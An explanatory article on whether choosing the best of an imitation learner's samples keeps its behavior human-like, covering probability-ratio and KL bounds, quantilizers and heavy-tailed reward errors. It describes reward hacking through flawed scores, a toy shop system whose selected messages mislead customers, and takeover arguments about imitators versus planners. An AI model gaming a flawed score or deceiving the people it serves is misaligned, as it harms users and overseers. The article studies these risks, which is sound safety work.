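# Does choosing among an imitator's own samples keep its behavior human-like?

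## Imitators, samples and selection

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model, the imitator, learns to act by copying the recorded behavior of one or more people, the demonstrator. Large language models are first trained this way, learning from a huge amount of human writing to continue a text as its author would have. A single answer from an imitator is often mediocre, so a common practice, called best-of-n, is to draw many answers, score each one and keep the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the model.

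People disagree about whether choosing among an imitator's samples is safe. Some argue that the chosen answer is always one the imitator already produces, so it will be human-like if the imitator is. Others reply that an imitator also produces, very rarely, answers no person would give, and that a search through enough samples will find them.

### How an imitator learns

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat both the demonstrator and the imitator as policies, meaning rules for picking the next action given everything that has happened so far. An informal proposal on the forum LessWrong, *just imitate humans*, gives an example in which a group of people in a house with a computer respond at the keyboard to images, videos and audio files. Their keystrokes are the actions, and whatever comes between keystrokes is an observation. The learner fits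 a policy to this record. Once its makers are satisfied with the fit, they freeze the policy and run it.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) describes how a neural network is fitted in small steps. The network takes in a context from the record and outputs a probability for each possible next action. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the action the person took, and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make that action slightly more probable. It then repeats this with another context.

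For text, the action is a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

$$P(\text{text} \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x) \cdot P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \cdots P(w_k \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $w_1$ to $w_k$ are the tokens of the text in order. Training searches for the parameters that give the recorded texts the highest total log-probability. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that this is a special case of behavior cloning, the most basic method of imitation learning, which engineers have also used to teach cars to drive.

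A language model usually goes through this kind of training twice, first on general text (pretraining) and then on prompts paired with good answers written by people (supervised fine-tuning). Both phases rely mainly on imitation, according to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well, so the resulting model is no longer a pure imitator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the whole sequence.

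"The demonstrator" is singular only for convenience. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, developers train a language model to imitate almost all sources of written text, which come from many people. What the demonstrator would do is therefore a statistical matter of what proportion of those people would write each possible response.

### Drawing many samples and keeping one

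The usual way to turn an imitator's probabilities into text is to pick the first token at random according to those probabilities, add it to the context, and repeat until the text is complete. The finished text is one sample. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) mentions the alternative of taking the most likely token at every step, but then the same prompt produces the same text each time and there is nothing to choose among. The base distribution is the set of probabilities that the imitator gives to each possible output before anyone chooses.

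Suppose a customer writes to a shop about a lamp that arrived broken. An imitator trained on the clerks' past correspondence draws twenty replies. A second program, the selector, estimates how pleased the customer would be with each, and the shop sends the reply with the highest estimate. This procedure is best-of-n with n equal to 20.

The selector can be a fixed test, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Often it is a reward model, which Liu and colleagues describe as a model of human comparisons. People look at two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and the reward model learns to score each answer so that a larger gap between two scores means people more consistently prefer the higher-scoring one. The score is only an estimate of quality and can be wrong. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that best-of-n treats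 this estimate as the true reward.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. Selecting among the imitator's samples is a low-effort way to do better than the average person it imitates, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes the method's empirical performance as strong.

### Support, probability ratio and KL divergence

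Three measures describe what selection does to a distribution, and the shop's letters can illustrate all three. Suppose the imitator writes only three kinds of reply. In the ordinary reply, the shop apologizes and encloses a claim form. In the careful one, it apologizes and sends a replacement the same day. In the rash one, it promises the customer a free lamp every year for life. The selector ranks replies only by how pleased the customer would be, so the rash reply comes first, the careful one second and the ordinary one last.

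| Reply | Base distribution | After best-of-20 | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 12.2% | 0.14 |
| Careful | 9% | 69.6% | 7.7 |
| Rash | 1% | 18.2% | 18.2 |

An ordinary reply goes out only if all twenty drafts are ordinary, which has probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12.2%. A rash reply goes out if at least one of the twenty is rash, which has probability $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18.2%. A careful reply goes out the remaining 69.6% of the time. With two hundred drafts, a rash reply would go out 87% of the time.

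Support is the set of outputs with probability above zero. It is the same in both columns because, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, every output that best-of-n returns came from the base distribution. If the imitator had given the lifetime of lamps a probability of exactly zero, no number of drafts would have produced it. But exact zeros are rare in real models. A language model's last step, the softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities and gives every finite string of tokens some positive probability, unless someone has blocked certain outputs outright. Wahi concludes that literal support is usually the wrong distinction to draw, since a behavior can be in the support and still be so improbable that nobody will ever sample it.

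The probability ratio is a better measure because it directly shows how much selection has amplified the one reply the shop would regret. It is an output's probability after selection divided by its probability before, and it has a mathematical upper bound for a given n.

The third measure, KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), compresses all the ratios into one average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

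The divergence of one distribution from another compares how likely each output is under the two. For each output drawn from the first distribution, we divide its probability under the first by its probability under the second and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats. For the table, the divergence of the selected replies from the base distribution is 1.71 nats, and with the two distributions swapped it is 1.59 nats.

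The order can matter far more than that. Suppose the shop's real clerks write the ordinary reply 91% of the time, the careful one 9%, and the rash one never. With the clerks first and the imitator second, the divergence is about 0.01 nats, a nearly perfect match, because it averages only over replies the clerks write. With the imitator first, the divergence is infinite, because the imitator writes the rash reply 1% of the time and the clerks never do. Two people could therefore calculate correctly from the same pair of distributions and reach opposite conclusions about how good the copy is. The rash reply is a tail error, which is an output that the imitator produces rarely and the demonstrator would never, or almost never, produce.

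### Four things "human-like" can mean

Much of the disagreement about selection comes from the word "human-like", which covers at least four different standards.

The weakest standard is that some human could do the act. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) relies on this standard when it says that predicting humans cannot elicit capabilities beyond those of any conceivable human. The rash letter passes, since a clerk could have written it. But a person could type any string of characters by luck, so the standard rules out any text only if "could do" means "could do on purpose". A working design for a machine beyond all human understanding would then fail it.

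A second standard is that the act occurs about as often as it does among humans. Best-of-n violates this by design, since the shop wants the careful reply to go from 9% to 70%. The shop presumably wants bad acts to occur as often as they do among humans and good acts to occur more often. A selector can deliver that only if it can tell good acts from bad ones.

Another test is whether a judge could tell the work from a human's. The result depends a lot on how much of the work the judge sees. One letter promising lamps for life could pass for a clerk's mistake, but a judge who read all hundred letters would find eighteen such promises and notice that no group of clerks writes like that. Work can also fail this test by being better than anything the demonstrator ever wrote.

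The last standard is that the behavior doesn't cause disasters that humans don't cause. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a guarantee of this kind as the main result of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It applies to an imitator that consults the demonstrator when it is unsure. If an event, such as a "dangerous" one, would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the guarantee puts an upper limit on its likelihood with the imitator acting instead. Style is irrelevant to this standard, since a letter in a style no clerk ever used may be harmless and a long run of normal letters could add up to a fraud.

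An argument that selection is safe can succeed for one of these and fail for another. If a human could have produced any of the imitator's outputs, then a human could have produced the selected one, however many drafts it was chosen from. But we can't infer from this how often that output will be selected, or what will happen once the shop has sent it to ten thousand customers.

### The case that selection is safe, and the case against

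The first position is that choosing the best of an imitator's samples is safe if the imitator itself is safe. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does that. Its main advantage, he wrote, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so you can be confident that it won't hatch an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless you would do that in its place. He also objected that most realistic systems cannot mimic a person exactly. The first position extends the safety argument to best-of-n, which only selects from drafts the copycat might have produced anyway. If none of the copycat's possible acts is catastrophic, then neither is the best of them.

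Cohen and Hutter's November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine* gives the fullest defense of the starting point. They first argue that an imitator that took total control of humanity and then let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to distinguish from one. No human has ever gained such control, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitation learner, however, will likely imitate people well. They infer that anyone who predicts catastrophe from such a system needs a very careful argument, because the target it is trained toward, "indistinguishability from humans", is itself safe.

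This argument concerns imitation without selection. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators sharply with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, whose makers train them "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and they regard those systems as a serious danger. Best-of-n is somewhere between the two, because its drafts come from an imitator but are selected for competence. The argument's first premise is also ambiguous in a way that matters more when selection is used. Humans may have failed to gain total control because few of them want it, or because none of them had the means. If they mostly lacked the means, then an imitator's safety rests partly on its having human limits, and people use selection to get past those limits.

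According to the second position, the added step treats "what the imitator might do" as a list of acts and ignores their probabilities, some of which are tiny and some mistaken. A good imitator can match its demonstrator closely on average and still put a little probability on acts the demonstrator would never choose. These acts almost never appear in ordinary use, but selection can make them much more likely if the selector scores them highly. Computers can also search on a scale that people cannot, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out. A clerk does not write ten thousand replies in order to send one. Cohen and Hutter have themselves contributed to this worry. With Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, they wrote *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), which argues that keeping a reinforcement learning agent close to a predictive model of a trusted policy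 does not reliably control it. That paper is about reinforcement learning, so whether its conclusion applies to best-of-n needs a separate argument.

Wahi works through a small example in which each position is right for some numbers of draws. The example has five possible outputs with made-up probabilities and involves no language model. The selector's two favorites are a fairly poor output with a base probability of 3.5% and a worse one with 0.5%. Average true quality, on a 0 to 1 scale, is 0.31 without selection and rises to 0.68 with best-of-n at eight draws. With more draws, the selector picks the rare bad outputs more often, and the average falls to about 0.10 as the number of draws approaches four thousand. The set of possible outputs stays the same throughout. Wahi also warns that, in practice, errors that are rare under ordinary sampling are also rare in the data people use to check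 a selector, so a selector may pass its checks and still have these errors.

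## What can be proved when the copy is exact

A perfect imitator would, for every prompt, give each output exactly the same probability as the demonstrator. No real imitator achieves this, but assuming it does removes tail errors and leaves only the effect of selection. Selection then never produces an act that the demonstrator would never do, but it can make the demonstrator's rare acts more common, up to a limit that takes a few lines to derive.

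### The most that selection can amplify an act

Let $p$ be the probability that one sample contains a particular bad act. Best-of-n can return the act only if at least one of the $n$ samples contains it. One sample lacks the act with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent samples all lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$, and at least one contains it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Therefore

$$P(\text{best-of-}n \text{ returns the act}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np.$$

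The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Dividing by $p$ shows that the probability ratio is at most $n$.

The derivation assumes nothing about the selector. Even a selector built to do as much damage as possible can only rank the bad act first whenever it appears among the samples, so it chooses that act with probability at most $1-(1-p)^n$. The "act" can also be a class of outputs, such as every reply that promises free lamps, with $p$ as the total probability of the class.

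Suppose clerks do something disastrous in one decision out of a million, and the imitator makes a million decisions. Without selection, the expected number of disasters is 1. With best-of-1,000, it is at most about 1,000, because the imitator writes a billion drafts, about a thousand of them are disastrous, and the worst possible selector would send nearly all of those. With a million drafts per decision, that selector would send a disastrous draft in 63% of decisions.

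How close selection comes to this ceiling depends on where the selector ranks the act. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability for the case where no two outputs share a score. For an output $y$, let $F(y)$ be the chance that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then

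$$P(\text{best-of-}n \text{ returns } y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

This is the chance that no sample ranks above $y$, minus the chance that every sample ranks below it. If the selector ranks the disastrous act below the median output, best-of-1,000 can return it only when all thousand samples come from the bottom half, which has probability $2^{-1000}$. Depending on the selector, choosing among a thousand samples can therefore raise the expected number of disasters from one to a thousand or reduce it to almost zero.

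### The KL bound

Researchers more often report the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the base distribution. For best-of-n they use a simple formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. To derive it, suppose there are so many possible outputs that no two samples ever tie. Give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the probability ratio at rank $u$ as $n u^{n-1}$, which never exceeds $n$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that best-of-n returns:

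$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u].$$

The returned output's rank is the largest, $u$, of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$. Substituting this gives the formula, which comes to about 3.6 nats at $n = 100$ and about 8.2 at $n = 10{,}000$, so a hundredfold increase in samples adds only 4.6 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However large $n$ is, selection can at most return the better output every time, which doubles its probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula also overestimates the divergence for the shop's letters, but by less. It gives 2.05 nats for twenty drafts,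 while the true value was 1.71.

The gap is small when each output is so improbable that $n$ samples rarely contain the same one twice, as is typical of long replies. It can be large for a short factual question. When Beirami and colleagues asked a Gemma model "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already well above the true divergence at about twenty samples. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, later proved the bound under wider conditions that allow different outputs to share a score. He also showed that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and each output has its own score.

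A small KL divergence protects much less against a rare act than a small probability ratio does. If an act has a base probability of one in a million, best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000 decisions, and its divergence is at most 3.6 nats. But another policy with a divergence of 3.6 nats could do the act about 30% of the time, as long as it kept all other outputs in their usual proportions. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, so all of it can come from making one act more likely. Gui and colleagues similarly warn that policies with equal KL divergence can behave in radically different ways.

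### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a selection method that limits the probability ratio directly. A quantilizer ranks the acts in a base distribution by a score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, such as the top 10% when $q = 0.1$ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution might reflect how likely a human is to do each act.

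Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact definition. An act above the cutoff has its base probability $D(a)$ divided by $q$, an act below it gets zero, and an act that straddles it gets whatever probability is left. No act becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be some harm that act $a$ does and that the score leaves out. Writing $Q$ for the quantilizer's distribution, the expected harm is

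$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

If the clerks' letters cause an average of $2 each in unforeseen trouble, a quantilizer's letters cause at most $20 each on average with $q = 0.1$, and at most $200 with $q = 0.01$. These bounds hold even if nobody knows what the trouble is or which letters cause it. The same argument applies to best-of-n, with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

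A quantilizer is easy to build from an imitator by setting a threshold score that only the top 1% of samples reach and drawing until one reaches it. Beirami and colleagues, who study this procedure as "rewind-and-repeat", show that it takes 100 draws on average and makes every output above the threshold exactly 100 times as likely as it is under the imitator. Best-of-100 also draws 100 samples and makes no output more than 100 times as likely, but it comes near that limit only for the highest-scoring outputs. It makes an output at the 99.9th percentile 91 times as likely and one at the 98th percentile 13.5 times as likely, while the quantilizer makes the first 100 times as likely and never produces the second. The quantilizer's average output is at the 99.5th percentile, compared with the 99th for best-of-100.

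Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher average score than a quantilizer with the same worst-case limit on expected harm. Suppose a method does some act $t$ times as often as the demonstrator. All of the demonstrator's expected harm might come from that act, in which case the method's expected harm is $t$ times the demonstrator's. So the worst case depends only on the largest ratio of the method's probability for an act to the demonstrator's. For a given limit on that ratio, the highest average score comes from giving the top-scoring acts as much probability as the limit allows and all other acts none, which is what a quantilizer does.

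The proof assumes that what the score leaves out can only make an act worse. Carey examines what happens without this assumption. He splits an act's true value into the score and a hidden part, and supposes that the hidden part lowers the true value of the demonstrator's acts by at most $k$ on average. When the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus $k/q$, and with the right $q$ no method has a better guarantee. The result is similar if the hidden part can be positive up to a fixed limit.

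If the hidden part can instead be enormously good but has a limit on how bad it can be, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top-scoring act or imitating. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. To see why, suppose one in a thousand of the shop's replies warns the customer that the lamp may catch fire. Customers dislike this reply, so a selector that predicts how pleased they will be ranks it near the bottom, and the quantilizer never sends it. The clerks' letters may do well on average only because these warnings offset harm done elsewhere. A quantilizer would drop the warnings and could still multiply the harm.

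Even where the guarantee holds, a quantilizer's usefulness depends on which acts score highest. If $q$ is large, the quantilizer picks mostly mediocre acts. If $q$ is small and every very high-scoring act is harmful, it picks almost only harmful acts. Its expected harm is still at most $1/q$ times the demonstrator's, but that bound may be far too high.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers had better true performance on all three tasks than the agents that maximized the flawed score. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also hopped much better than the plain imitator, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a driving task and on pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions,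 but the theorem concerns an ideal quantilizer that knows the base distribution, while Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

### When the size of a false score matters

Best-of-n and quantilizers use the score only to rank outputs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the score's size. It trains the model to maximize the average score minus a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base distribution. The optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$.

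An example from an online forum shows how much this can matter. An imitator can write a million ordinary sentences, all equally likely, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. It can also write one bad sentence, just as likely as each of the others, that the selector mistakenly scores at 100,000. The table compares the methods, with two values of $\beta$ for the KL penalty.

| Method | Chance of the bad sentence | Average score of the ordinary sentences it picks |
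|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 |
| Best-of-100 | about 1 in 10,000 | 99 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 21{,}700$ | about 1 in 10,000 | 50.04 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 10$ | practically certain | 90, but it almost never picks one |

Picking at random from the top 1% means choosing among about 10,000 sentences, one of which is bad. Best-of-100 draws 100 samples, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being the bad sentence. Under the KL penalty, the bad sentence's factor is $e^{100000/\beta}$. Keeping that factor to about 100 requires a $\beta$ of roughly 21,700, which makes the best ordinary sentence less than half a percent more likely than the worst ordinary one. No value of $\beta$ gives the benefit of selection while keeping the bad sentence rare.

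Best-of-100 would behave the same if the false score were a billion instead of 100,000. Capping all scores at 100 would remove the special danger that such a large score creates under the KL penalty. The table also assumes that training finds the ideal policy, but a real training run learns from outputs it has sampled and might never sample the bad sentence. Best-of-n becomes riskier with more samples, and best-of-1,000,000 returns the bad sentence 63% of the time.

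Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If it is, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, with no more true quality than the base model.

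This can happen when a score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Scores above a million then occur once in a trillion samples. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 samples makes them ten million times as likely and raises the average score by at least 10, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. A policy that produces scores above a billion once in 100 million samples also raises the average by at least 10. It makes those scores ten billion times as likely, but its divergence is only about 0.0000002 nats. Best-of-100 could not do this, because it cannot make any output more than 100 times as likely.

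When the score has light tails, a limit on KL divergence does limit the average score. Mroueh proves that if the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average score can rise by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-100, this bound is $2.7\sigma$, fairly close to the actual gain of about $2.5\sigma$ for normally distributed scores.

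Heavy-tailed errors can still undermine best-of-n, though, because errors also affect how the outputs are ranked. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does, and then raising the threshold. They assume that error and true quality are independent. If the error has sufficiently heavier tails than the quality, the average quality of the kept outputs eventually returns to its level without selection, because extremely high scores then almost always come from extreme errors, which are unrelated to quality. If the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

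Under independence, very strong selection at worst achieves nothing. But it can do harm when the largest errors belong to outputs that are worse than average, as in Wahi's five-output example. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice.

They also looked at the tails of two real reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The medium-sized model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring inputs also found nothing that a policy could usefully exploit. Producing the best input found 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence that the errors are light-tailed, and other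 reward models may have different errors.

### Selecting at every step

The limit of $n$ applies to one selection. Many tasks take several steps, and one can select at each of them. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and at each step the system draws $n$ candidates, keeps the best and continues from there. Each selection can multiply the probability of that step by up to $n$. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it can grow by a factor of up to

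$$\underbrace{n \times n \times \cdots \times n}_{T} = n^T.$$

With $n = 10$ and $T = 20$, selecting among ten samples at every step can multiply the probability of a sequence by at most $10^{20}$. Drawing ten complete sequences and keeping the best one can multiply it by at most 10, although both methods draw 200 steps in all. The upper bound on KL divergence is 28 nats for selection at every step and 1.4 nats for selection among the ten complete sequences.

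Suppose a dispute with a customer takes twenty messages, and a clerk has an independent 10% chance of shading the truth in the shop's favor in each one. The selector ranks shaded messages higher because they save the shop money.

| Method | Average number of shaded messages | Chance that all twenty are shaded |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2 | $10^{-20}$ |
| Best of 10 whole disputes | 4.2 | at most $10^{-19}$ |
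| Best of 10 at each message | 13 | about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

No clerk would ever have misled a customer in all twenty messages, but a shop that selected at each message would do it about once in 5,000 disputes. A rule that checked each message for human-likeness would miss this, because each message would still be of a kind that clerks write one time in ten.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If each shaded message does a fixed amount of damage, the total rises from 2 units to 13, still within the factor of 10 for a single selection. The larger factor matters for harm that requires many coordinated steps, such as a long fraud. MIRI likewise lists repeated games as a situation where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

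Selecting whole sequences is safer by this measure, but it isn't always possible. A program that exchanges messages with a customer can't hold ten real conversations and keep only the best, so it must either select message by message or predict the customer's replies. Selecting in parts can also save computation. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting block by block generally achieves a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples as selecting whole sequences.

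### Possible for a human, but no longer typical

With an exact copy, selection returns only things a human could have done, but it may change how often they occur. Suppose one letter in a thousand is the work of a skilled manipulator. Sending the most persuasive of 1,000 sampled letters (best-of-1,000) would then send a manipulative one up to 63% of the time, though any one of these letters could still pass for a clerk's work.

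Even with smaller $n$ and a harmless selector, anyone who can see the scores can easily detect the change, though being detectable does no harm in itself. A judge who receives one letter, equally likely to come from best-of-100 or straight from the imitator, can guess that selection produced it whenever its score is in the top 4.5% of the imitator's letters. A limit that Mroueh derives for this kind of comparison implies that no judge can be right more than about 97% of the time, and this rule reaches that limit if scores vary continuously.

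But some acts are harmless only while they are rare. A clerk who refunds a customer without asking for a receipt costs the shop a few dollars. If the selector ranks such refunds highly, and their share of letters rises from one in a thousand to more than half, customers will hear about it and some will send false claims. The shop's losses could then grow by much more than a factor of $n$, even though a human clerk might have written any one of the letters. The limit on expected harm doesn't cover this, because it holds only if the harm from each letter is fixed.

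## What follows when the copy is imperfect

A real imitator gives some probability to acts its demonstrator would never choose. Best-of-n can make these acts up to n times as likely, just as it can with the demonstrator's own rare acts. The damage depends on how many such errors remain after training and how highly the selector ranks them.

### Why training leaves errors in

Training scores the imitator only on texts that people wrote. Each text adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the imitator gave it, and this loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A text that nobody would write never appears in the training data, so giving it probability raises the loss only by leaving less probability for the real texts.

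The imitator that gave 1% to the shop's rash reply has a loss only about 0.01 nats higher than a perfect imitator's. The opposite mistake raises the loss more. If clerks write a reply 1% of the time and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, the loss rises by 0.08 nats, and if the imitator gives it zero, the loss is infinite. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, describe this kind of training as "zero-avoiding" and argue that it only weakly penalizes text no human would produce. Noise in the record makes this worse, because a model that has to cover a few garbled pages also gives probability to garbled text that nobody wrote.

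Reversing the order of the KL divergence would fix the imbalance. The loss would then depend on how likely people are to write the imitator's own samples, and it would be infinite if the imitator produced something people never write. But nobody can calculate this loss, because nobody knows the exact probability that a person would write a given text. Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that gives extra weight to human-written tokens the model already finds likely, and they mix it with the usual loss. People preferred samples from GPT-2 models fine-tuned this way. The approximation still uses only human texts, so it discourages non-human ones only indirectly.

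Even with perfect training data, an ordinary language model gives every token sequence a positive probability, because its softmax makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, which is never zero. All such models therefore have the same support, however good or bad they are. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives an example. A tokenizer splits each text into tokens in one standard way, but many other token sequences spell the same text. A model gives all these nonstandard sequences positive probability, even if none appeared in its training data.

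Some alternatives to softmax can give tokens a probability of exactly zero. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) proposes functions that learn from the data how many tokens to exclude. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) analyzes sparsemax, which keeps the k highest-scoring tokens at each step, where k depends on the scores. Developers can also cut off unlikely tokens after training. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability.

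These cuts remove whatever the model gives a low probability, so they can remove things people do and leave in things people never do. If a cut removed 5% of the clerks' choices at every token, only about one in 28,500 of their 200-token letters would survive it. A disastrous letter that used only likely words would pass. The cuts make random nonsense rarer, but they can't make the imitator's support match the demonstrator's.

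### An imitator that is 0.1% junk

Suppose an imitator behaves exactly like the demonstrator 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces junk that the demonstrator would never produce. It gives every human output 0.999 times the correct probability, so its training loss is above a perfect imitator's by

$$-\ln 0.999 \approx 0.001 \text{ nats}$$

per output. For a 200-token letter, that is 0.000005 nats per token. Nobody could tell from the training loss that anything was wrong, especially since nobody knows what a perfect imitator's loss would be.

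A much worse model can likewise have only a slightly higher loss. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) repeats an argument by van den Oord and Dambre about a model that produces white noise 99% of the time and otherwise draws from an excellent image model. The combined model's loss per image is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, higher than the excellent model's. This is a small difference, since the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats even for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

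The table shows how often best-of-n returns junk from the 99.9% human imitator with three selectors. One ranks all junk above every human output. Another ranks a tenth of the junk above every human output and the rest last. The third ranks all junk last.

| Samples | All junk on top | A tenth on top, the rest last | All junk last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | $10^{-28}$% |
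| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | practically never |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | practically never |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% | practically never |

A selector that ranks all junk first outputs junk with probability $1-0.999^n$, the highest probability possible for any selector. A selector that ranks junk last outputs it only if all $n$ samples are junk, which has probability $0.001^n$. The imitator and its training loss are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the selectors rank junk.

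The middle column is perhaps the most worrying, because selection helps at first. With two samples, the junk rate falls from 0.1% to about 0.02%, since the selector rejects most junk. The rate returns to 0.1% with ten samples and reaches 1% with a hundred. A developer who tested this system with two or three samples would reasonably conclude that selection removes junk, but that conclusion would be wrong for a thousand samples.

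Best-of-n mostly returns outputs that the selector ranks in roughly the top $1/n$ of the base distribution, so the rate of junk after selection depends on how much of that slice is junk. If 0.1% of the imitator's outputs are junk and they get the same spread of scores as human outputs, junk makes up 0.1% of every slice, so selection doesn't change its rate. A better imitator also helps. If only one output in a billion is junk, best-of-10,000 will return junk at most once in 100,000 decisions, even if the selector always ranks junk highest.

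### When the imitator lacks a human ability

Imitators also go wrong when they can't do what the demonstrator does. Christiano's example in *Against mimicry* is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the rest of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

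By many measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks the blocks slowly. For example, the KL divergence KL(robot ‖ person) is about 3 nats if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks the blocks slowly.

Something similar could happen with the shop's letters. A clerk looks up an order and tells the customer when it will arrive. An imitator with no access to the orders can't look up the date, but it can still write a letter that looks like a clerk's and confidently gives a date unrelated to the actual delivery.

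Christiano concluded that training an imitator doesn't guarantee that it won't do things its user wouldn't do. He added that we wouldn't want such a guarantee, because we want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Suppose slow stacking, the best thing the robot can do, is a tail error that occurs once in a thousand attempts. A selector that checks 1,000 attempts for standing blocks would then find a slow success 63% of the time.

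In an online discussion, the person who proposed copying a household at a keyboard replied to the blocks example that an imitator might fail in this way if it had too little data or approximated ideal prediction badly. It would still learn every human ability it could, he argued, and people who complain that it should find another way to do the task are really wishing for a more capable AI that is also safe. This is a fair answer to the charge that imitators are not useful enough, but it is less reassuring about safety, because every real imitator approximates ideal prediction badly somewhere, and a selector may favor the places where it does.

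### Meeting halfway

Christiano's own response was to have the human make the imitation easier. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game with three players: Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI system that is learning the task; and Eva, another AI system that tries to tell their work apart. Hugh always does the task, but tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's. Arthur just tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh would learn to stack the blocks slowly, and Arthur could then copy him and succeed.

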